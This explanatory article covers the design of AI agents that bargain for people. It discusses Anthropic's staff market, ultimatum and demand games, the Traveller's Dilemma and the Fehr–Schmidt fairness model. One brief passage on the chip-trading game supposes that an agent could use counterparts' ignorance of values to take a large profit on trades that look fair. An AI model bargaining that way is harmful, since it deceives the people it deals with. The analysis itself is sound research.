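# Designing agents that bargain for people to match human expectations

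## Agents that bargain for people, and what those people expect

A bargaining agent is a computer program that haggles, trades or divides a shared resource on behalf of a person, called its principal. The other side of the deal, whether a person or another program, is its counterpart. Work on such agents draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and on behavioural economics, the study of how people make economic choices in practice. Much of this work deals with the problem that an agent may get the best price or the largest share it can and still produce a result that the people concerned refuse or do not want.

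Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market of this kind that the AI company ran among its own staff in December 2025. 69 employees each received a budget of $100. In interviews of under ten minutes, they told Claude, the company's language model (a program that converses in ordinary text), what they would sell, what they would buy and how they wanted their agents to behave. Agents running on Claude then did all the trading and could not ask their principals for approval. One employee, Rowan, wanted a bicycle, and another employee's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for $75. Rowan's agent pointed to the state of the tyres and the latch and proposed $55, the seller's agent suggested $65, and they agreed on that price. Rowan had asked the agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout.

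Agents that bargain for people have only recently become commercial products. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues judged that agents could not yet handle even the renewal of a mobile phone contract. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), Li and Shi list several products on sale, including Pine AI (where Li works), which negotiates bills by telephone for its customers, and 11x.ai, which runs outbound sales. A company called CarEdge charges $40 a month for an agent that haggles with car dealers, according to Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025). Some retailers, including Amazon, block shopping agents from their sites, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

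### The 2008 statement of the problem

The difficulty predates these products. *Artificial agents learning human fairness* (De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) described it in multi-agent systems, in which several agents, whether programs or people, act in the same environment. Many such systems work with people or on their behalf, for instance in bargaining, distributing resources or scheduling the de-icing of aircraft. Their designers usually assume individual rationality, meaning that each agent chooses whatever maximises its own material payoff and expects the others to do the same. Behavioural economists had found that people do not fit this assumption, because they also care how their share compares with everyone else's. An agent that relies on it may therefore misjudge the people it deals with and fail to achieve its goals.

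De Jong and colleagues gave two reasons for building fairness into agents. First, people are not individually rational, so an agent that is may not behave as they expect. Second, even when no people are involved, individually rational play leaves every participant with a bad result in some interactions, and strategies that consider fairness or the common welfare do better. The first is a reason to match whatever people expect, while the second is a reason to adopt any rule that improves the results, whether or not it resembles human behaviour.

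This concern also appears in research on language-model agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) treats both capability and fit with users' expectations and social norms as conditions of sensible deployment. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) notes that the usual metrics for bargaining tasks rarely include fairness, perceived satisfaction or trustworthiness, and calls for judging agents on these as well as on scores.

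### Whose expectations

The 2008 phrase "human expectations" covers both agents that interact with people and agents that operate on behalf of people. In a bargain, the person the agent represents (the principal) and the person it bargains with (the counterpart) expect different things. The principal expects the agent to obtain something worth having, on terms and in a manner the principal would endorse. The counterpart expects to receive an offer worth accepting and not to be insulted.

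An agent can satisfy one side and fail the other. Suppose an agent has $100 to divide with a stranger and proposes to keep $95. Its principal might be delighted with $95, but the stranger finds the offer insulting and rejects it, so neither side gets anything. An agent in Anthropic's market failed in the opposite way. It satisfied the seller by buying a snowboard, but its principal already owned an identical one.

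The two failures also come to light differently. A counterpart can veto a deal, so an agent that offends the counterpart usually finds out at once, and its principal loses the deal. The principal of an agent that acts alone has no such veto and learns of a poor deal afterwards, if at all. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) lists several ways an agent's objective can differ from its principal's: the two may have different preferences, the agent may draw a wrong inference or make something up, or the principal may be unable to put the preference into words. The snowboard example falls somewhere between the last two, since the short interviews did not always bring out much detail.

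People also have expectations about how an agent reaches a deal. One participant in Anthropic's market reminded Claude that the other traders were coworkers, "so it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". An agent that saved this person $20 through relentless pressure would have disregarded the instruction. Baarslag and colleagues cite the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire from negotiation research, which identifies four kinds of feeling that predict whether people will accept an agreement. A payoff in dollars measures only the first, which concerns the material outcome. The others concern the self (whether one lost face), the process (whether the other side listened) and the relationship (whether the deal leaves a good basis for the next one).

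### The basic terms

Researchers on multi-agent systems define an agent as anything that can act on its own in some environment to meet its objectives. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck count people as agents too in their survey from the same year, *Fairness in multi-agent systems*. But when software acts for somebody, "agent" normally means the software.

A payoff is what an agent materially receives. If the folding bike is worth $80 to Rowan, a price of $65 yields a payoff of $15. Utility is a number that ranks results by how much an agent prefers them. Textbooks often use the two words interchangeably, which assumes that an agent ranks results only by its own payoff. If Rowan would feel uneasy about underpaying a colleague, a price of $40 could bring a higher payoff than $65 but a lower utility. The Fehr–Schmidt formula, which subtracts a penalty for unequal shares, is one way to quantify this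 difference.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the survey's version, two prisoners each confess or deny a joint crime. Each receives a payoff of 5 if both confess and 1 if both deny. If only one confesses, that prisoner takes all the blame and receives 0, while the other receives 10. Whatever the other does, a prisoner gains by denying (10 instead of 5, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore deny and receive 1 each, and this is the only equilibrium.

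A result is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. The equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would have preferred 5. Pareto optimality is a weak test, and it does not measure fairness. When two people divide $100, a split of $99 and $1 is Pareto-optimal, because the second person can gain only at the first one's expense. A split of $40 each with $20 unclaimed is not Pareto-optimal, though many people would find it more agreeable.

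The disagreement outcome is what each side has if they don't reach a deal. In a car sale, the seller keeps the car and the buyer keeps the money. The reservation value is the worst set of terms that a principal would still prefer to that outcome. Li and Shi give the example of a seller who asks $15,000 for a used car and tells the agent, "minimum I'd accept $12,000, walk-away below $11,500". If a buyer is willing to pay up to $13,500, any price between $12,000 and $13,500 leaves both better off than no sale. The instruction is ambiguous, however, because it contains two lower limits. Li and Shi count an agreement at $11,500 as a breach, so the binding limit is $12,000, but an agent could easily take it to be $11,500.

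If the buyer's limit were $10,000, the right result would be no sale. The number of agreements an agent reaches is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves its principal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that negotiate for individuals, requires the agent to reach an agreement within the principal's mandate when one is possible and to make no agreement otherwise. The agent must also stay within its authority and keep the principal's secrets.

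### Two games and their textbook solutions

Researchers mostly study these questions in two simple games. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum, say $10. If the other player, the responder, accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. They play once, with no chance beforehand to talk or learn about each other.

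The standard solution works backwards from the last move. Collins, in *Sequential games*, goes through it in whole dollars. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer of $1 or more. At $0 the responder gets nothing either way and may accept or reject. There are therefore two solutions. A proposer who foresees the response offers $1 to a responder who would reject $0, and $0 to a responder who would accept it.

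De Jong and colleagues call the smallest positive offer "the Nash equilibrium" of the game, which is a little loose, because the game has many. If the responder plans to reject anything below $4 and the proposer offers exactly $4, neither can gain by changing plans alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. Theorists set it aside because it depends on an empty threat. Once the proposer has offered $1, a responder who cares only about money loses $1 by refusing. Theorists instead require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every player's plan remains a best reply from each point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. This matters for designing agents because the textbook advice to offer almost nothing is sound only if the threat to refuse is empty, and people do refuse small offers.

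In the demand game, all players simultaneously claim shares of a sum R. If the claims x₁, x₂, … add up to no more than R, each player receives their claim, and anything left over is lost. If they add up to more, no one receives anything. De Jong and colleagues call this the Nash Bargaining Game; *Reasonable Nash demand games* (2021) uses "divide-the-dollar" for the version in which the players share a fixed sum.

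Individual rationality gives almost no guidance here. When two players divide $100, a player who expects the other to claim $70 does best to claim $30, and one who expects a claim of $30 does best to claim $70, so 70–30 is an equilibrium. So is every other pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100, such as 50–50 or 99–1. Both players claiming the whole $100 is also an equilibrium, even though they both get nothing, because neither can gain by changing only their own claim.

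In 1953, John Nash proposed a way to choose among the efficient equilibria, which *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) re-examines. His method blurs the sharp limit at R, so that claims totalling slightly more than R still have some chance of going through, and finds which equilibrium remains as the blur shrinks. For two players who divide money and care only about the average amount they receive, let h(x₁ + x₂) be the probability that both claims go through, which falls as the total rises past R. Player 1 chooses x₁ to maximise x₁ · h, which requires h + x₁h′ = 0, where h′ is the rate at which h changes. Player 2's choice requires h + x₂h′ = 0. Both conditions can hold only if x₁ = x₂, so the even split remains. People also commonly settle on the even split, although nothing suggests that they reach it by this reasoning.

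### From describing people to instructing agents

A descriptive model describes how people behave, and a prescriptive model specifies how an agent should behave. De Jong and colleagues proposed basing the second on the first "in a way that guarantees alignment with human expectations". One of their surveys shows how much this involves.

In one study, 50 faculty members and students chose where to station a robot in a vegetable shop, on the line between two pickup points, A and B, so that "all customers will be satisfied". Each customer would want the item at A with probability 0.6 and the item at B with probability 0.4. Stationing the robot at A minimises the average wait, but 45 of the 50 placed it between A and the middle. Suppose the points are two units apart and customers wait halfway between them. With the robot at distance a from A, customers for A wait a + 1 and customers for B wait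 3 − a, so the average wait is 1.8 + 0.2a. The most frequent answer was a = 0.6. Compared with a robot at A, this raises the average wait from 1.8 to 1.92, about 7 per cent. Customers for A wait 1.6 instead of 1, and customers for B wait 2.4 instead of 3.

The result shows how these respondents balanced the two groups, but it does not settle where a shop should station its robot. The respondents answered a question about satisfying everyone, and a manager who wanted the shortest queues would have asked a different one. De Jong and colleagues preferred the human answer because their system was to work on behalf of customers. Another designer would also need a reason for choosing an answer, and the resulting agent would depend on that reason.

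If the aim is only to have offers accepted, the agent needs a description of the counterpart and can keep maximising its own payoff. Baarslag and colleagues place much of the research on negotiating agents in this tradition, which they call negotiation analysis. It recommends a strategy for one side, given a description of the other, whereas game theory recommends strategies for all sides at once. If a responder will accept $3 out of $10 but nothing less, such an agent offers $3 and keeps $7.

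An agent for a principal who dislikes lopsided deals might offer the same responder $5. The agent's own utility should then include a concern for fairness, but the evidence for that concern has to come from the principal, because the average player in an experiment may want something else. If the designer wants better results for everyone in the system, the agent's resemblance to people matters only to the extent that it improves those results.

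An agent that imitates people without a specific reason can pick up habits that nobody asked for. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that people dividing resources tend to put equity ahead of Pareto efficiency, so they sometimes pass up gains that would have made nobody worse off. Some principals would want their agent to do the same, but a company that sends an agent to buy spare parts probably would not.

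## Why an agent that only maximises its own payoff can end with less

People rarely play the ultimatum game as the textbook solution predicts, with a minimal offer that the responder accepts. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. On average, proposers offered 40.4 per cent of the sum and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of offers. Across the individual results, average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent and rejection rates from zero to 40 per cent.

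Some of the variation comes from the way researchers run the game. In some experiments, responders state the lowest offer they would accept before seeing one. Rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher in these experiments, so an agent that asks for a counterpart's minimum beforehand may get a tougher answer than the same person would give to a real offer. The amount at stake had little effect on proposers. The estimated share they offered fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest sums in the data and the largest, which was almost 18 per cent of a country's yearly income per head. Responders refused less often when more money was at stake. But the median sum was only $10, so these figures are a weak guide to bargaining over a car or a salary.

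Most of these experiments used students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, usually for a day or two's wages. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. In industrial societies the average is typically close to 44 per cent. Responders differed even more:

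- The Tsimané of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half of the offers gave the responder 30 per cent or less.
- Hadza foragers in Tanzania rejected 24 per cent of all offers, and 43 per cent of those that gave them a fifth or less.
- The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half almost as often as low ones. Henrich and colleagues connect this with local customs of gift-giving, in which a large gift places the recipient under an obligation.

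Two features of a society, how much its members gain from working together and how much they rely on markets, accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers. A proposer's age, sex and relative wealth had no significant effect.

### What a low offer earns

A responder may refuse an offer out of dislike for unequal shares or for some other reason, but in either case the proposer gets nothing. A proposer who offers x out of a sum R keeps R − x if the responder accepts. If p(x) is the probability of acceptance, the proposer expects to earn (R − x) · p(x). This table uses illustrative acceptance probabilities for a sum of 100.

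| Offer | Probability of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 90 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 70 | 56 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 60 | 57 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

When splitting 100 with a responder, an agent that assumes people accept any positive sum offers 1 and expects to keep 99. If only one responder in fifty accepts that offer, the agent earns about 2 on average. A proposer who offers 40 earns 57 on average if 95% of responders accept.

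A moderately greedy proposer loses less than this. According to Henrich and colleagues, responders in industrial societies reject offers below 20 per cent with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. At those rates, a proposer who offers 19 out of 100 would earn between 32 and 49 on average, compared with about 50 for an even split, which nearly everyone accepts. But the rates cover all offers below 20 per cent, and an offer of 1 is presumably rejected much more often than an offer of 19.

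In the table, offering too little also hurts the proposer more than offering too much. The proposer loses 17 by offering 20 instead of 40, and 7 by offering 50 instead of 40. An agent that is unsure how its counterpart will respond therefore does better to err on the generous side, at least where responders do not also refuse generous offers, as the Au and Gnau did. Such uncertainty is hard to avoid. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic Man" in Cross-cultural Perspective*, report that small changes in the rejections they recorded greatly change their estimate of the most profitable offer.

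### The objection from accurate beliefs

De Jong and colleagues concluded from results like these that designers should make agents explicitly aware of fairness and other concerns that people have. An agent can take fairness into account without valuing it. The agent in the table that offers 40 maximises only its own payoff, but it earns more than the textbook agent because it accounts for how often people refuse. The textbook agent fails because it assumes that everyone else is selfish too.

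Some human proposers may be doing the same. Henrich and colleagues noted in 2001 that students' offers are generally consistent with maximising their earnings, given how often other students refuse. They also describe the dictator game, in which the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. Without the threat of refusal, students most often give nothing, although a smaller group gives half. Other adults in industrial societies give more, between 40 and 50 per cent on average, according to the 2005 article.

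In that article, Henrich and colleagues also redrew the student data from an earlier experiment in Pittsburgh 1,000 times and compared the average offer with the most profitable one. The average offer was higher in about 86 per cent of the redraws, and they conclude that even these students offered more than would have earned them the most money. But 86 per cent is below the 95 per cent that researchers usually require, so the students' motives remain uncertain. The evidence that proposers gave away more than they needed to is much stronger in several of the small-scale societies, including the Achuar of Ecuador and the Orma of Kenya, where the average offer was higher in practically every redraw.

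This generosity shows that many people care about the other side. An agent that wants a person to accept its offers needs to know about that concern but does not need to share it, so the generosity does not justify building fairness into agents. The Tsimané refused no offers, so an agent that offered them the minimum might well have earned the most, although only five of the 70 offers were 20 per cent or less. Acceptance rates cannot settle whether an agent ought to care about the counterpart for the counterpart's own sake, because that is a moral question.

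### The Traveller's Dilemma

The 2008 work relies on a second game, in which accurate beliefs are not always enough. Kaushik Basu, the economist who devised the game, describes it in *The Traveler's Dilemma* (Scientific American, 2007). An airline has damaged identical antiques bought by two travellers, Lucy and Pete, and its manager does not know what the antiques are worth. The manager asks each traveller to write down a price in whole dollars between 2 and 100, without conferring. If the claims match, each traveller receives that amount. If they differ, each receives the lower claim, plus $2 for the traveller who made it and minus $2 for the other.

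Suppose both intend to claim 100, which would pay them $100 each. Lucy can do better by claiming 99, which pays $99 plus the $2 bonus, for a total of $101. If Pete foresees this, Pete's best reply is 98, which pays $100. Against any claim x above 2, the best reply is x − 1, which pays x + 1. If they keep undercutting each other this way, the claims reach the minimum of 2 after 98 steps. A traveller who claims more than 2 against a claim of 2 receives nothing, so neither can gain by changing their claim. Both claiming 2 is the only Nash equilibrium, and it pays $2 each.

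People consistently claim amounts close to the maximum, such as $98, rather than the equilibrium amount, and typically earn $90 or more, according to de Jong and colleagues. Training in game theory does not remove the pattern. In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma* (Becker, Carter and Naeve, 2005), members of the Game Theory Society submitted a strategy and stated what they expected the others to play. Very few expected and played the equilibrium. A fifth chose the cooperative solution of claiming the maximum, even though a claim of 99 never pays less than a claim of 100 and sometimes pays more.

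High claims also depend on the bonus and penalty being small. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), a teaching page, notes that claims in the laboratory converge on the minimum when the bonus and penalty are large, although in theory their size makes no difference. This may be because larger amounts make it more profitable to undercut and more costly to be undercut. With a bonus of $2, undercutting the other traveller by a dollar gains $1 compared with matching the claim. With a bonus of $50 it gains $49, and a traveller who is a dollar too high loses $51 instead of $3. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca changed the bonus and penalty separately for each player. They found that when both players' amounts changed, the whole effect on a player's claim came from the change in that player's own bonus and penalty. This suggests that people attend to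 their own payoffs in this game too, even though they stop well short of the equilibrium. People also differ in how far they follow the reasoning, as *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) found, so an agent needs to estimate the whole spread of likely claims.

The objection from accurate beliefs still holds when the other player is a person. If the person claims $98, an agent that claims $2 receives $4 and the person receives nothing. A selfish agent that predicts the person's claim will instead claim $97 and receive $99.

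The objection fails when two selfish agents play each other. In the Traveller's Dilemma, if each correctly predicts the other's claim and picks the most profitable reply, both must claim $2. Each then gets $98 less than if both had claimed $100, and better predictions would not help because their predictions are already right. In the ultimatum game, two such agents would agree on a split of 99 and 1, which is unequal but still shares out the whole sum.

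Agents can avoid this outcome if each also gives weight to the other's payoff. Suppose each agent maximises its own payoff plus w times the other's. When both claim 100, an agent that moves to 99 gains $1 and costs the other $3, so the move is worthwhile only if w is below one third. With a larger weight, 100 and 100 is an equilibrium, but for weights between one third and 1, so is every other pair of equal claims, including 2 and 2. The agents must therefore also expect high claims from each other. An enforceable agreement to claim 100 would work as well, even if neither agent gave any weight to the other's payoff. The game thus supports the second of the two reasons de Jong and colleagues gave, that selfish play can leave all participants worse off even when no people are involved.

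### A trading game that aggressive agents won

In one recent experiment, the agents that asked for the most also did best. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, by Crystal Qian of Google DeepMind and colleagues, compares 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, programs that update explicit probabilities as they get new evidence. All played the same game in groups of three.

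Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns to propose a trade, such as six blue chips for ten green ones, and the other two decide separately whether to accept. If both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade. If neither accepts, everyone keeps their chips. Each player makes three proposals, so a game has nine turns. The human players received a bonus equal to the increase in the value of their chips in one of their two games.

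Suppose Ana values blue chips at $0.20 each, Ben values them at $0.90 each, and both value green chips at $0.50 each. If Ana gives Ben ten blue chips for ten green ones, Ana gains $3 and Ben gains $4. If Ana gives only six blue chips for the ten green ones, Ana gains $3.80 and Ben gains $0.40.

The Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each set of values that the other players might have. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, which is its profit multiplied by the chance that somebody accepts, as with (R − x) · p(x) in the ultimatum game. The agent assumes that the others accept any trade that leaves them better off, so after each answer it discards the values that would have led to a different answer.

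The researchers measured each group's total gain as a share of the largest total that would leave no player worse off.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |

The Bayesian agents' lead over people was statistically significant with three and four colours but not with two. Both language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

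In the three-colour game, an accepted proposal earned a Bayesian proposer $3.17 on average, a human proposer $1.21 and GPT-4o $0.44. Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused. People tended to propose trades of one chip for one, even though they were anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect. GPT-4o's accepted proposals offered almost 1.8 chips for each one requested. It often agreed to give away chips early and then lacked them when a better trade came along.

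This result shows that selfish agents can do well when their beliefs about the other side are accurate. Every group contained only one kind of player, so the Bayesian agents bargained only with copies of themselves, which do accept any gain, as the agents assumed. The experiment did not test how these agents would have done against the 216 people.

A high group total also does not show that hard bargaining produced it. When a player sells blue chips for green ones, the number of green chips affects only how the two players divide the gain, because green chips are worth the same to both. The total gain is the number of blue chips traded times the difference in what each blue chip is worth to the two players. Ana's generous proposal creates $7 of value (10 × $0.70) and the aggressive one only $4.20 (6 × $0.70). The Bayesian agents may have led because they were good at finding who valued which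 chips and never refused a profitable trade. Qian and colleagues did not test these factors separately from the agents' aggressive terms.

The same agent could misinterpret a person's refusal. Suppose Ben is a person and rejects six blue chips for ten green ones because the trade seems unfair. The agent reasons that Ben would have accepted if six blue chips were worth more than $5 to him. It therefore rules out every value above about $0.83 per blue chip, including the true value of $0.90, and its update rule never restores a value it has ruled out. It may then offer Ben better terms than necessary, or give up on a trade that would have benefited both. An agent that expects some people to refuse profitable trades would still consider the true value possible.

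### When aggression pays

An agent can ask for more when it loses little from a refusal. In the ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing. In the trading game, it uses up one of nine turns, but the players can still trade their chips later. If V is what a proposer still expects to earn after a refusal, the expected payoff from offering x becomes (R − x) · p(x) + (1 − p(x)) · V.

With the illustrative probabilities from the ultimatum example, V is zero when the proposer has a single chance, and the best offer is 40. Suppose instead that a refused proposer may make one more offer to a new responder, with the full 100 still available. The second chance is worth 57, the expected payoff from offering 40. The average payoff is then 59.85 from a first offer of 40, 67.4 from an offer of 30 and 68.5 from an offer of 20. The proposer should therefore open at 20, although half of all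 responders will refuse. With four chances, it should open at 10. Because a profitable strategy can produce many refusals, the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of how well an agent bargains.

The result changes if a low offer makes later bargaining harder. When the second offer goes to the same person, who may be annoyed by the first, V could be well below 57. If V falls below about 53, opening at 30 beats opening at 20, and if it falls below about 7, the best opening is 40 again. Delay also lowers V if the goods lose value or the other side can find another partner.

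What the counterpart can see also matters. A responder in the ultimatum game knows exactly how much the proposer would keep. In the trading game, players see how many chips there are but not what they are worth to the others, so a one-for-one trade can look fair while giving most of the gain to one side. An agent might use this to take a large profit on terms that people accept, at least until they learn what its principal gained.

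A refusal does even more harm when the two sides deal with each other over months or years. Qian and colleagues see no reason to expect their Bayesian agents' success to carry over to real negotiations, especially repeated ones that depend on trust. An agent buying one used car from a stranger can treat a refusal as the loss of one seller among many, but an agent that renews a supply contract every year also has to count the later contracts it might lose.

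## Models of what people count as a fair split

To get its offers accepted, an agent has to estimate how often people will refuse them, but past results cover only situations that someone has already tried. A model of why people refuse can extend those results to other offers, larger groups and different rules. The best-known model comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who assumed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) that some people are purely selfish while others are inequity-averse, meaning that they will give up money to make shares more equal.

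### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

If n players receive payoffs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Each sum runs over all the other players j. The formula starts from the player's own payoff and subtracts a penalty for every player who has more, weighted by alpha (α), and for every player who has less, weighted by beta (β). Dividing by n − 1 keeps the penalties from growing just because more people take part. Suppose three players receive $50, $30 and $20, and the one with $30 has an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.3. This player is $20 behind one player and $10 ahead of the other, so the utility is 30 − 0.3 × 20 − 0.15 × 10 = 22.5. The gap between the other two players does not affect this result.

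Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They rely on a 1989 study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked people to rank divisions of money between themselves and someone else. Participants strongly disliked having less than the other person. Many also disliked having more, but less strongly.

Fehr and Schmidt also keep β between 0 and 1. A negative β would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. They believe that such people exist but leave them out because including them would hardly change the results of the games in the paper. The upper limit rules out absurd behaviour, since a player with β above 1 who is ahead would burn a dollar just to narrow the gap by $1. Giving the dollar to the other player narrows the gap by $2, so it is worthwhile if β is above 0.5.

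α has no such limit. A player who is behind will pay $1 to reduce the other player's payoff by y dollars if α(y − 1) is at least 1, which means y is at least (1 + α)/α. The $1 must reduce the other player's payoff by at least $3 if α is 0.5, but only by $1.25 if α is 4. A player who refuses a low offer is likewise giving up money to reduce the other player's payoff.

### The smallest share a person will accept

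Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers a share s of the sum, and s is less than half. The proposer would keep 1 − s, so the responder would be behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to the responder. Refusing is worth zero, since both players then have nothing and there is no gap. The responder therefore accepts if

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

With an α of 0.6, this acceptance threshold is 0.6/2.2, or about 27 per cent. The general formula can be written as 1/(2 + 1/α), which is always below one half because the denominator is always above 2. Even a responder with a very large α would accept an equal split, because it leaves them no worse off than the proposer and refusing it would lose them half the sum.

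When a responder is offered a share s of more than half, accepting is worth s − β(2s − 1), which is positive for any β below 1. The formula therefore implies that people accept every offer of more than half, so it cannot describe the Au and Gnau, who often refused such offers.

De Jong and colleagues extended the threshold to larger groups. In their version of the ultimatum game, n − 1 players take portions of a sum R one after another and the last player receives whatever remains. If the worst-off player has x, the others together have R − x, so the gaps add up to R − x − (n − 1)x, or R − nx. The worst-off player accepts if x is at least α(R − nx)/(n − 1), which rearranges to

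x ≥ α/(αn + n − 1) · R

For three players and an α of 0.6, this is 0.6/3.8, or about 15.8 per cent of the sum. With two players, the expression reduces to the earlier threshold. De Jong and colleagues apply the same limit to the demand game by letting players cancel the split after comparing their payoffs.

As the group grows, the threshold falls faster than the even share. A player with an α of 0.6 requires 55 per cent of an even share in a group of two, 47 per cent in a group of three and 40 per cent in a group of ten. When one player in a pair gets less than an even share, the other gets the difference, so the gap between them is twice the shortfall. In a larger group the other players divide that difference, so the same shortfall produces a smaller average gap.

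An agent that divides money among several people should check whether each person would accept their share, not just the person with the smallest one. Checking only the smallest share is enough when everyone has the same α and β, as in de Jong and colleagues' experiments, but these values differ between people. Suppose three people receive 10, 15 and 75. If the one with 10 has an α of zero and the one with 15 has an α of 4, the person with 15 refuses even though the person with 10 accepts.

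### From thresholds to an acceptance curve

Under the two-player condition, a responder accepts an offer s below one half if their α is at most s/(1 − 2s). The probability that a random responder accepts is therefore the fraction of people whose α is no higher than this.

Fehr and Schmidt suggest a simple distribution in which 30 per cent of people have an α of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. The corresponding thresholds are zero, a quarter, a third and four ninths of the sum. A selfish proposer dividing a sum of 100 can then expect the following.

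| Offer | Responders who accept | Average payoff to the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 30% | About 30 |
| 25 | 60% | 45 |
| 33.3 | 90% | 60 |
| 44.4 | 100% | 55.6 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 |

The best offer is a third of the sum. Raising an offer without reaching the next threshold gives money away, since no additional responder accepts it. In practice, though, an agent should offer slightly more than the threshold. If the real threshold is slightly above a third, an offer of a third loses 30 per cent of responders and earns 40 instead of 60, whereas an offer of 35 per cent would earn 58.5 under the same distribution. The 1999 paper's equation for the best offer uses 0.3 and 0.4, but its table gives one third and four ninths. An agent that used 0.3 would fall below the threshold.

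Proposers who dislike being ahead offer more. Fehr and Schmidt measure this dislike with β, which they set at 0 for 30 per cent of people, 0.25 for 30 per cent and 0.6 for 40 per cent. Proposers with a β of 0 offer a third, and those with a β of 0.6 offer half. Those with a β of 0.25 offer four ninths, which gives them a utility of 52.8, slightly more than the 52.5 they would get from offering a third.

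With these figures, the average offer is about 43 per cent of the sum, close to the average in Oosterbeek and colleagues' pooled results. But responders would refuse only 3 per cent of offers, compared with about one in six in those results. One likely reason is that the model's proposers know exactly how thresholds vary, while real proposers have to guess.

### When one person's refusal changes nothing

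The thresholds above apply only if a refusal removes the inequality. Fehr and Schmidt also consider a game in which one proposer makes the same offer to several responders, and one of those who accept, chosen at random, gets the deal. A responder who refuses while someone else accepts gets nothing and still has less than the proposer, so even a strongly inequity-averse responder may accept almost any offer.

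In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière with five competing responders, the average offer had fallen to 15 per cent by the last of five rounds, and 71 per cent of responders in that round were willing to accept an offer of zero. The experiment was small, but there is stronger evidence for the reverse case, in which nine proposers competed for one responder. In four countries, the responder received nearly the whole sum after five or six rounds. An agent that buys from one of many interchangeable sellers may therefore get terms that the same sellers would refuse in a two-person bargain, and their acceptance would not mean that they considered the terms fair.

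### What the formula leaves out

The formula depends only on the final shares, but people also respond to how an offer came about. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Blount in which responders knew whether the proposer or a random device had chosen the offer. Some refused unequal offers in both cases, but the smallest offer they would accept was significantly higher when the proposer had made the choice. The proposer's alternatives matter too. According to de Jong and colleagues, people refuse an offer of 20 per cent much less often when the proposer's only other option was to give 80 per cent.

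Models of reciprocity take intentions into account. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, people want to help those who mean well by them and hurt those who mean them harm. Each player judges the other's intention by comparing the payoff they get from the other's action with an equitable payoff. The model covers only two players who choose without seeing each other's move, so it does not suit most bargaining. Falk and Fischbacher, among others, later extended the approach. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes reciprocity from retaliation between regular trading partners, who may retaliate because they expect to gain later. People who reciprocate respond to friendly or hostile acts even when they can gain nothing.

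Another option is to keep the Fehr–Schmidt formula and let its weights depend on intentions. According to Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest do this by adding an amount to α that varies with the other player's conduct. If an agent's hostile manner raised a responder's α from 0.5 to 1, for example, the threshold would rise from 25 to 33 per cent, and the responder would reject an offer of 30 per cent that they would otherwise have accepted. People may not treat a program's offer as somebody's deliberate choice. Blount's result suggests that they would then accept lower offers, but that result involved a random device, which differs from an agent that follows a person's instructions.

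People also pay to punish others in games where they are not dividing a fixed sum. In a public goods game, each player can put money into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players. With four players and a tripled pool, each dollar contributed returns only 75 cents to the contributor but $3 to the group. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt review, 73 per cent of players contributed nothing in the final round. When players could pay to reduce each other's earnings, about 80 per cent contributed everything.

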